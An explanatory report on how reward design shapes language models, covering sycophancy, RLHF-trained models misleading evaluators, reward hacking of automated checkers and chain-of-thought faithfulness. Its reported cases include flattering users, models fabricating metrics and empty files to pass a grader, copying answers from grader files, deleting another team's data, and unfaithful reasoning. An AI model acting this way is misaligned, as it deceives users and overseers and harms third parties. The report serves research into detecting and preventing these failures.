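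OpenAI gave more detail about testing in its second account. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models early, and treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests look good.

Neither account compares models trained with and without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the flattery that signal caused. OpenAI wrote only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The episode is much better evidence about detection, because OpenAI had many tests and real users' ratings and still missed a change that became obvious within two days.

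### Why preference data favours agreement

Researchers had suspected well before this that human feedback causes sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and looked for the cause in HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used these comparisons in a regression to predict which response people had chosen.

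A single feature changed a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, the size of the preference in the example above. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted a win, but truthfulness also helped.

The effect of these mixed signals depended on the method. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, the selected answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences can't fully explain its sycophancy.

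They then wrote replies to 266 misconceptions. Claude 2's reward model scored a sycophantic reply higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison rather favored the sycophantic reply, because it was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction gave no explanation. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often for harder misconceptions.

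Users are often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how far each response agreed with it.

| Dataset | Chosen response agrees more | Equal | Chosen response agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

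Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a true fact. They conclude that the data doesn't support the simple story that people teach models to flatter.

That describes the raters fairly, but the first table in this section shows how far training can push a preference of this size. A reward model could also learn to favour agreement from cases where the user was right, and then favour it where the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable response by 23 percentage points, while raters for Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

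Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't remove the problem. In the same study, researchers trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they de-emphasised them. The researchers chose those values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

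### Whether people prefer flattery, and what it does to them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a personal dilemma taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the person to be in the wrong. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people talked to either a sycophantic or a more critical chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

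People who got the sycophantic version were more convinced they were in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the live conversations. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Yet they rated its replies higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

A warm, human-like style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, so a developer couldn't fix this by toning down the language. The live conversations are harder to interpret than the imagined dilemmas because nobody knew who had been at fault in the conflicts people discussed, and some participants may have been right to feel more certain.

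In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared ratings with accuracy for four versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed only in their instructions. To measure accuracy, they asked each version about common misconceptions while a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer. Separately, 200 people each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics.

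| Instructions | Accuracy under pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the top row (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | – |
| None | 59.6% | +0.64 |
| Agree, with gentle criticism | 44.7% | +0.47 |
| Agree strongly | 8.7% | +0.52 |

The most accurate version got the lowest ratings for satisfaction and respect. The other three versions' ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the model with no special instructions, although their accuracy ranged from 59.6% to 8.7%. A developer who chose by ratings would have rejected the most accurate version and had little reason to avoid the least accurate one. An ordinary knowledge test wouldn't have helped either, since all four scored between 53% and 55% when nobody argued with them.

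The policy questions had no right answers, so people weren't knowingly choosing wrong ones. The accurate version may also have done worse because it was blunt. Naveed and Fain didn't vary tone and agreement separately, so they can't tell whether a kinder version that still disagreed would have done better. In a second study, 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on their emails, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between chatbot versions.

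*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, a 2026 study of repeated use, reports that most people given a choice picked a sycophantic chatbot over a more balanced one. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Because these users wanted the flattery itself, it is harder to remove without losing their approval.

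Personal advice has no reference answer to check against, but a developer can test for flattery by telling a chatbot the same story from each side. If it tells both parties they are in the right, it has contradicted itself, whoever was at fault. Naveed and Fain found that the model with no special instructions did this in 25% of 1,591 conflicts, and the strongly agreeable version did it in 63%.

### An experiment in which people approved more wrong answers

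*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), unlike these studies, followed people's judgments of the same tasks before and after training. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, and other researchers have often cited it as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question on a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a small DeepSeek model wrote code for competition-style problems. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program had to pass all of them to count as correct.

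Wen and colleagues trained the reading model in two ways, once with a reward model that had learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and once with a reward model that had learned from Arena votes. They didn't have enough human judgments for programming. In a pilot, people had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own, so Wen and colleagues rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests.

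The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could look at the passage, while the students had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
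|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points for reading with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 for programming. The team calculated this rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, to make the comparison fair. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

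The evaluators were still careful with the trained models' answers. The readers used their full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540). But training had changed the answers. Before training, the reading model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other. Afterwards, it argued consistently and backed wrong answers with invented statistics or selective quotations.

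The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the code often passed. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%. Yet the evaluator found an error in the original model's program with the first test and approved the trained model's program.

When the team trained models on correctness itself as a control, correctness improved and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often. A detector that looks for signs of deception inside a model did no better than chance on the models trained for human approval, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

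### Faults in the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but not the passage. It couldn't check whether an answer was right or a quotation was real, so it could only score how convincing the argument sounded.

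The model being trained rarely had enough information either. The code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the cut passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the cut passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model could do little but guess and then argue for its guess. In their rerun of the original code, it chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

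The programming task had a milder version of the fault. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

They then corrected one of the three experiments, the reading task with a general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 because the older model couldn't take in such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering and improved the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original setup it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

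They also ran the new setup with the passages cut again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage produced most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, didn't return. Changing either the model or the prompts must have been enough to remove it, so the original result seems fragile. Their criterion is strict, though, because a model is also winning approval without doing better if its reward rises while its accuracy stays flat.

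The original team replied that the flawed reward was part of the design. They meant a reward model without the passage to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article. They added that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they had never rewarded or instructed the model to deceive anyone. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

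The reply is partly convincing, because a rater judging the zelvamol answers without the leaflet is much like a reward model without the passage. But the paper didn't mention these choices, and it described the setup as standard. The reply also explains why the reward model lacked the passage much better than it explains why the trained model did. Developers may have to rely on raters who can't check an answer, but they would normally try to give the model the text it has to answer questions about.

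### What survives of the result

The human measurements still stand, since Chandna and colleagues collected no human judgments and don't dispute that evaluators approved more wrong answers after training. But the claim that this happens under ordinary RLHF no longer holds, at least for the reading task. The experiment shows what a model can learn when it usually can't find the right answer and the reward doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That can happen in practice, for instance with obscure questions, but it isn't typical.

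The programming result is better supported, though nobody has repeated the experiment with the faults corrected. It is also less relevant to preference rewards, because the training reward came from a weak automatic check rather than a model of people's choices.

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in real products, though through feedback from users rather than paid raters. The GPT-4o update fits that description. When a chatbot flatters a user, that same user is usually the one who clicks thumbs-up, whereas a paid rater judges a reply to someone else.

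The corrected model got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody has checked whether people would find those answers more convincing than the wrong answers it gave before training. This matters because accuracy and the false positive rate can rise together, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would not notice the higher false positive rate.

### Reading approval and accuracy at successive checkpoints

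Suppose a developer tests five checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training, on 1,000 questions about medicines. Raters without the medicines' leaflets approve or reject each answer, and a pharmacist with the leaflets marks it right or wrong. The figures are invented.

| Checkpoint | Average reward | Right answers | Approved answers | Wrong answers approved | False positive rate |
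|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0 | 600 | 640 | 160 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 700 | 722 | 120 | 40% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 720 | 802 | 154 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 700 | 861 | 210 | 70% |
| 4 | 1.5 | 660 | 899 | 272 | 80% |

The reward and approval rise at every step, so a developer who watched only those two would keep training and release checkpoint 4. That checkpoint gives 60 more right answers than the starting model, but also 112 more wrong answers that raters believe.

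Up to checkpoint 1, training works as intended. The model gives 100 more right answers, and raters accept fewer wrong ones because there are fewer to accept. From checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 4, approvals rise by 177, of which only 25 are for right answers and 152 are for wrong ones.

Checkpoint 2 is difficult to judge. It has the most right answers, but its lead of 20 over checkpoint 1 could easily be chance, because the margin of error on that difference is about 40 if the checkpoints answered separate sets of questions. The rise in the false positive rate from 40% to 55% is much less likely to be chance. Checkpoint 1 is the safer choice for questions about medicines, but the developer might reasonably choose checkpoint 2 for film recommendations.

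The false positive rate can also rise without the model's wrong answers becoming more convincing. As a model improves, the questions it still gets wrong tend to be harder, and raters would miss errors on those however the model wrote its answers. The developer can rule this out by comparing only questions that both checkpoints got wrong, as Wen and colleagues did. If raters approved 42% of those answers at checkpoint 1 and 54% at checkpoint 2, the wrong answers have become more convincing.

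The developer could then give raters the leaflets and have them judge checkpoint 4 again. If they approve 10% of its wrong answers instead of 80%, they had lacked only the information, and new comparisons made with the leaflets should give a better reward. If they still approve 60%, the answers are persuading raters even when they can see the correct dose, and the developer should go back to checkpoint 1 and stop using these raters' approval as the reward for medical questions.

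## Using checkable outcomes as the reward, and how they are gamed

The pharmacist used leaflets to mark those 1,000 answers about medicines. If a program did the marking and its marks became the reward, the model would learn to exploit the program's mistakes instead of the raters'.

### What a task needs before a program can replace raters

The program has to find the result in the response, judge it reliably, and test what the developer actually wants.

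A checker can reject a correct result because of how it is written. One that looks for "8 pm" will reject "20:00" and "eight in the evening". *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one audit, four versions of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct answers written in a different form.

A checker can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

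A perfectly reliable check can still test the wrong thing. Suppose a developer wants a program that works out when any patient can take the next zelvamol tablet. If the only test case is a patient who took one at noon and can take the next at 8 pm, a program that always prints "8 pm" passes. Formal proof checking has the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi point out that the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. A program can also check the names and length of a condolence letter, but not whether the letter is kind.

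### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: training on checks alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also published in *Nature*, comes close to comparing the two kinds of reward. The company DeepSeek trained two reasoning models from the same base model. R1-Zero received only rewards that a program could compute, while R1 also received preference rewards near the end of its training.

R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward, for a right answer or code that passed its tests, and a format reward, for putting the reasoning between the requested markers. The team avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models exploit them during large-scale training and retraining them takes a lot of computing power. It also left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness is hard to determine.

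R1-Zero was trained without examples of good reasoning, but its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average contestant's. Its reasoning also grew much longer, and it increasingly went back over its own steps.

That reasoning was also hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The accuracy reward did nothing to discourage this, since a right answer earned the same in any mixture of languages. For R1, the team therefore began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and added another reward:

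language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

If 900 of 1,000 words are in the right language, the reward is 0.9. Although a program computes this reward, it measures only style. In a test on a smaller model, language mixing grew steadily worse without the reward and stayed under control with it. Mathematics scores hardly changed, but coding scores fell slightly, which the team accepted because people prefer readable text.

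### What preference rewards added to DeepSeek-R1

R1 went through two stages of reinforcement learning, with more training on examples in between. The first stage used only prompts that rules could score. The second lasted 1,700 steps, and the team used preference rewards only in the last 400 because longer training on them could lead to gaming. In the paper's example, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse.

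Another DeepSeek model, rather than people, provided the helpfulness preferences. It judged each pair of responses four times in random order, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The chosen and rejected responses were of similar length overall, and the reward model scored the final answer but not the chain of thought. Gaming still occurred despite these sensible precautions against style bias.

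| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (% right) | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Codeforces rating | 1534 → 1687 | 1746 → 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (% wins) | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (% score) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard both have a language model compare chatbots' answers. In the first stage, checkable rewards alone had little effect on their scores but raised the AIME score by 15 points. In the second stage, AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and ArenaHard by 16.7, while AIME barely changed.

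The preference rewards probably caused those two large gains, but the scores cover all 1,700 steps, so they don't show how much came from the last 400. The preference reward also resembled the test, because the model that judged the training pairs used ArenaHard's own prompt format. This makes the ArenaHard gain weaker evidence that people would have liked the answers more.

### Passing a check without doing the task

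R1-Zero avoided the gaming of learned reward models, but it gamed a check in a later study. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models from 2024 and 2025 realistic jobs with files and software tools. In one job, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. It read the checking script, which checked for three numbers and a model file but never opened the file. R1-Zero then made up three plausible numbers, saved an empty file and passed.

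In another task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records. It found the answers in a file that the grader used, and copied them. Here the submitted result was correct, but o3 hadn't done the search.

R1-Zero gamed the task in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but learned mostly from examples. Thaman considers this strong evidence of a link between gaming and reinforcement learning, but not a clean test, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways. For instance, R1-Zero was not trained as an assistant, and it followed all the instructions in only 46.6% of prompts on a standard test, compared with 86.1% for DeepSeek-V3. That missing training may explain some of the gap in gaming.

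When Thaman restricted access to files, verified individual steps and tightened the format checks, the average gaming rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models still succeeded at about the same rate (82.8% against 83.2%).

A response can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning, or by none. R1's training data included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options each, so a blind guess had a 12.5% to 25% chance of earning the full accuracy reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to find a rule that explained a set of labels. The checker tested only whether the answer produced the right labels, and after RLVR one model listed the labels instead of giving a rule on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

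Some checkers have bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) gives examples such as accepting the first number in a response or treating printed text as a working program. A zelvamol checker that passes any reply containing "8 pm" would also pass one that lists every hour of the day. A checker that rejects correct answers can also change the model's behaviour. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a checker rejected answers in English, and the model learned to answer in Chinese.

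### False passes when right answers are rare

Suppose a model is learning to write programs like the one for zelvamol. The checker passes every correct program and 5% of the incorrect ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 attempts.

| Chance that a program is right | Right programs passed | Wrong programs passed | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 5% |
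| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 83% |

The checker is equally accurate in every row, but most of the programs it rewards on the hardest problems are wrong. With GRPO and eight attempts per problem, about 8% of groups in the last row contain a correct program, while 33% contain a wrong one that passed. If only one program in a group passes, it gets an advantage of about 2.65, as calculated earlier, whether or not it is correct.

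False passes do more damage when the model can repeat whatever earned them. If they are random, a wrong program earns 0.05 on average and a right one earns 1, so training still favours right programs. But the false passes may all come from one trick, such as printing the expected output, which the starting model uses in 5% of its attempts. The trick then earns as much as a right program, so training does not favour one over the other.

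The earlier formula for how training changes the odds of a behaviour gives the result of each case. Here, β is 0.1 and 1% of the model's programs are right before training.

| How wrong programs pass | Right programs after training |
|---|---|
| At random, 5% of the time | 99% |
| By a trick that works half the time | 96% |
| By a trick that always works | 17% |
| By a trick that always works, while 10% of right programs fail | 7% |

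In the third row, programs that use the trick still outnumber right programs 5 to 1, and all the other wrong programs have nearly disappeared. Almost every program then passes, but 83% of them use the trick. If half the programs had been right at the start, only 9% would have ended up using it. So the trick does the most harm on hard problems, where a developer also has the most to gain from training.

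### Experiments with faulty checkers

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested tricks of this kind on arithmetic problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, a model trained with an accurate checker reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker wrongly passed answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When it wrongly passed answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model didn't learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, which fits the second row of the table above.

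Random errors do less harm. On average, a right answer then earns more than a wrong one by

J = 1 − false pass rate − false fail rate

Training should slow as J shrinks, stop when J is zero, and favour wrong answers when J is negative. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tested this by randomly flipping code test results while training a small Qwen model on about 10,000 problems. With no errors, the trained model solved 20.8% of new problems on the first attempt. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% when most errors were false fails and 14.6% when most were false passes.

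Errors in real test suites are consistent but hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a well-known set of Python problems whose original tests let some wrong programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that these tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. A given wrong program passes every time, but only on one particular problem, so the model probably had no general trick to learn.

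A higher score after RLVR doesn't prove that the model learned from the check. In another study in the survey, a Qwen mathematics model gained 29.1 points on a benchmark when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 points with random ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one suggestion is that the Qwen model's training data already included the benchmark's questions. A developer can avoid misreading a higher score by including a training run with random rewards and testing on problems that are newer than the model.

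### Cheating rates across models

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often current models cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other extreme, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

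Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and overstepping a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

These rates can't be traced to one kind of reward. Most current chatbots were trained on both kinds, and the models in the tracker also differ in size, data and safety training. Google's models alone range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer would have to train copies of one model that differed only in the reward.

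The rates also depend on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. They passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating, so 37% of passes involved cheating, such as looking up published solutions. A developer who rewarded every pass would have reinforced cheating more than a third of the time. Strict instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

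Measured rates of cheating may also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds because the model can miss cases.

### Misleading a rater and slipping past a test

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes user ratings as a stand-in for helpful conversation and passing tests as a stand-in for working code. To game a preference reward, a model has to produce a response that looks good to the rater, but to game a verifiable reward it only has to pass the check without achieving the goal, so the response can look terrible. Any programmer who read the zelvamol program that always prints "8 pm" would reject it, while a rater without the leaflet might accept the polished reply.

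Reading a sample of the answers that passed is therefore a good way to find a faulty check. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared ways of catching models that hard-coded test answers or edited the test files. A language model that judged the solutions was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests added very little.

A faulty test is usually easier to fix than raters' preference for polished answers. The developer can add a test case in which a patient took a tablet at 9 am, rerun the tests on every stored program, and stop rewarding the trick the same day. Fixing the preference for polish requires the developer to equip the raters better and collect new comparisons, or to correct the reward model and risk moving the bias elsewhere. However, developers can only add tests for tricks that somebody has noticed.

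The two failures differ less when the checker is itself a language model. Gupta and Joshi report that such judges can approve a response consisting only of a colon. When researchers trained a model against a judge with this kind of weakness, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". The judge was supposed to compare answers with a reference, but the model got approval through wording, much as a chatbot does with a human rater. Further training of one judge cut its average number of false passes on the phrases that had fooled it from 655 to 42 per run. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges between 9% and 31% of the time.

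When an ordinary program can check the answers, it is usually a safer choice than a language model, even if it rejects more right answers. Wrongly rejecting an answer wastes it, but if the model being trained finds a repeatable way to get wrong answers accepted, it learns to do that instead of looking for right ones.

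## Checking whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning

A model can pass a check by working out the answer, by guessing or by using a trick, and passing doesn't show which. To find out, some developers have a second model scan the chain of thought for signs of cheating. But the chain of thought is also shaped by training and may not describe how the model got its answer.

Suppose a user quotes the zelvamol leaflet and asks when they can take the next tablet. The model writes that the leaflet allows one tablet every eight hours, that the user took one at noon, and that noon plus eight hours is 8 pm. This reasoning could be good in three separate ways: it could read well, it could be checkable by a reader, and it could be faithful, meaning that it is what produced the answer.

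A model that had settled on 8 pm before writing anything could still produce reasoning that anyone can check. A rough note such as "12+8, 20, ok" may show exactly how the model reached its answer, even though it is poorly written. A friendly paragraph about how painkillers wear off is pleasant to read but contains nothing the reader can check.

If raters see the reasoning, a preference reward encourages the model to write reasoning that reads well. It favours checkable reasoning only if the raters check it. An outcome reward doesn't directly reward reasoning for being readable, checkable or faithful, which is why R1-Zero could mix languages without losing reward. An outcome reward can still favour faithful reasoning indirectly, when the model can't find the right answer without writing out the steps.

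### When a reward model reads the reasoning

A reward model scores only text, so it can't distinguish faithful reasoning from a plausible story, and it may score the story higher. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) gave reasoning models questions with a cue that could sway the answer, such as a professor's opinion. They then looked for pairs of responses with the same answer, one with reasoning that mentioned the cue's influence and an unfaithful one that left it out. GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, scored the unfaithful response higher 63% of the time for a Gemini model and 71% for a Qwen model. Since both responses gave the same answer, correctness can't explain the difference in scores.

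In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested what happens when a model trains on such scores. In one task, a small Llama model solved mathematics problems. Its prompt contained a book of worked solutions, including the one for the problem at hand, and instructions not to use them. In the other task, the model chose "his" or "her" in sentences about people's occupations and had to avoid stereotypes.

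The team reran each prompt without the cue (the solution or the occupation) to find out whether the model had used what it was told to ignore. They counted a response as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotyped answer only when the cue was there and didn't acknowledge the cue in its reasoning. The table shows the share of unfaithful responses before and after DPO, with two reward models choosing the training pairs.

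| Task and way of answering | Before | After, 8B reward model | After, 27B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, one answer | 24.8% | 25.7% | 27.2% |
| Mathematics, majority of 16 | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.9% |
| Pronouns, one answer | 13.7% | 13.2% | 20.8% |
| Pronouns, majority of 16 | 14.1% | 9.8% | 25.0% |

The share rose in six of the eight comparisons. Both falls occurred with the smaller reward model on pronouns, so the damage depends on what a particular reward model scores highly.

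As a remedy, the team checked whether removing the cue changed the model's answer. If it did, they added a note to the response saying that the model had used the cue, and the reward model then scored the response with the note included. This lowered the share of unfaithful responses in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO, in one case from 25.0% to 7.5%. To use this method, however, a developer has to know in advance which cue to remove.

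### Measuring whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A more general test is to cut the reasoning short and make the model answer at once. If its answer after a tenth of the reasoning is the same as after all of it, the other nine-tenths made no difference. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned this into a score called causal importance. For reasoning that is T tokens long,

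causal importance = (1/T) × (JS(p_1, p_T) + JS(p_2, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T))

Here p_k is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first k tokens of its reasoning. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

JS(a, b) = H((a + b)/2) − (H(a) + H(b))/2

The entropy, or uncertainty, of an event with probability p is H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). With logarithms to base 2, JS is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

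Suppose two models both end up giving 8 pm a 90% probability. One model's probability rises as it writes out its reasoning, while the other's was already high before it started. To keep the sum short, the table uses four cutoff points instead of every token.

| Reasoning kept | Works it out: chance of 8 pm | JS | Decided beforehand: chance of 8 pm | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.004 |
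| First half | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0 |
| All | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Causal importance** | | **0.30** | | **0.001** |

In the first row, the average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1. Both 0.1 and 0.9 have an entropy of 0.47, so JS is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

Reasoning can get a low causal importance score even when the model used it to reach the answer. For example, a model might find the answer in the first tenth of its reasoning and spend the rest checking it. The score could then be no higher than about 0.1.

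Yu and colleagues' other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a reader can check the reasoning. They delete the final answer from the reasoning and have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out twice, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't. "Last tablet at noon, eight hours between tablets, add them" should score 1. "Add the interval to the time of the last tablet" should score 0, because the numbers are only in the question. The measure is lenient, since reasoning can skip a step and still score 1.

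### What outcome rewards did to reasoning on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle. Causal importance fell for 19 of them and sufficiency for 17. For 18 kinds, causal importance ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had more or less chosen its answer before it started to reason.

Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Where it improved by less, sufficiency fell on 63% of the puzzles. The 50-point threshold isn't sharp, though. On a set of hard competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 45 points (from 11% to 56%), yet causal importance still rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

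Most likely, the model didn't need to reason on many of these puzzles. The team trained another copy to answer directly, without reasoning. On puzzles where both scores had ended below 0.15, this copy was on average about 5 points more accurate than the one that reasoned. On the others, the copy that reasoned was 18 points more accurate. In an extreme case, a small Llama model learned to fill the reasoning section of its answers to a number puzzle with "reasoning process here", a phrase from its instructions.

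The models were small and could write at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning. A large model working on a problem that takes pages of algebra would benefit much more from using its written reasoning. Still, the results show that rising accuracy under RLVR is poor evidence that the reasoning produced the answers.

### Two remedies that worked

The simpler remedy is to show the model good reasoning first. Yu and colleagues took eight puzzles on which both scores had ended near zero and had a stronger model, o3-mini, write worked solutions as if teaching a student. They trained Qwen to imitate the reasoning but not the final answers, then applied RLVR as before. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets.

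The second remedy needs no examples. It adds one of the two scores to the reward for a right answer:

reward = score for the answer + weight × causal importance (or sufficiency)

A weight of 1 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally also raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), by contrast, training a model on examples of faithful reasoning cut its accuracy on questions about common misconceptions by about 20%.

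A model could earn the sufficiency reward just by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues checked for this by also removing any paraphrase of the question from the reasoning before the second model read it, and sufficiency still rose. The added rewards didn't reliably help on puzzles the model almost never solved, because the rewards contain no information about how to solve the puzzles.

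### Early gains that level off

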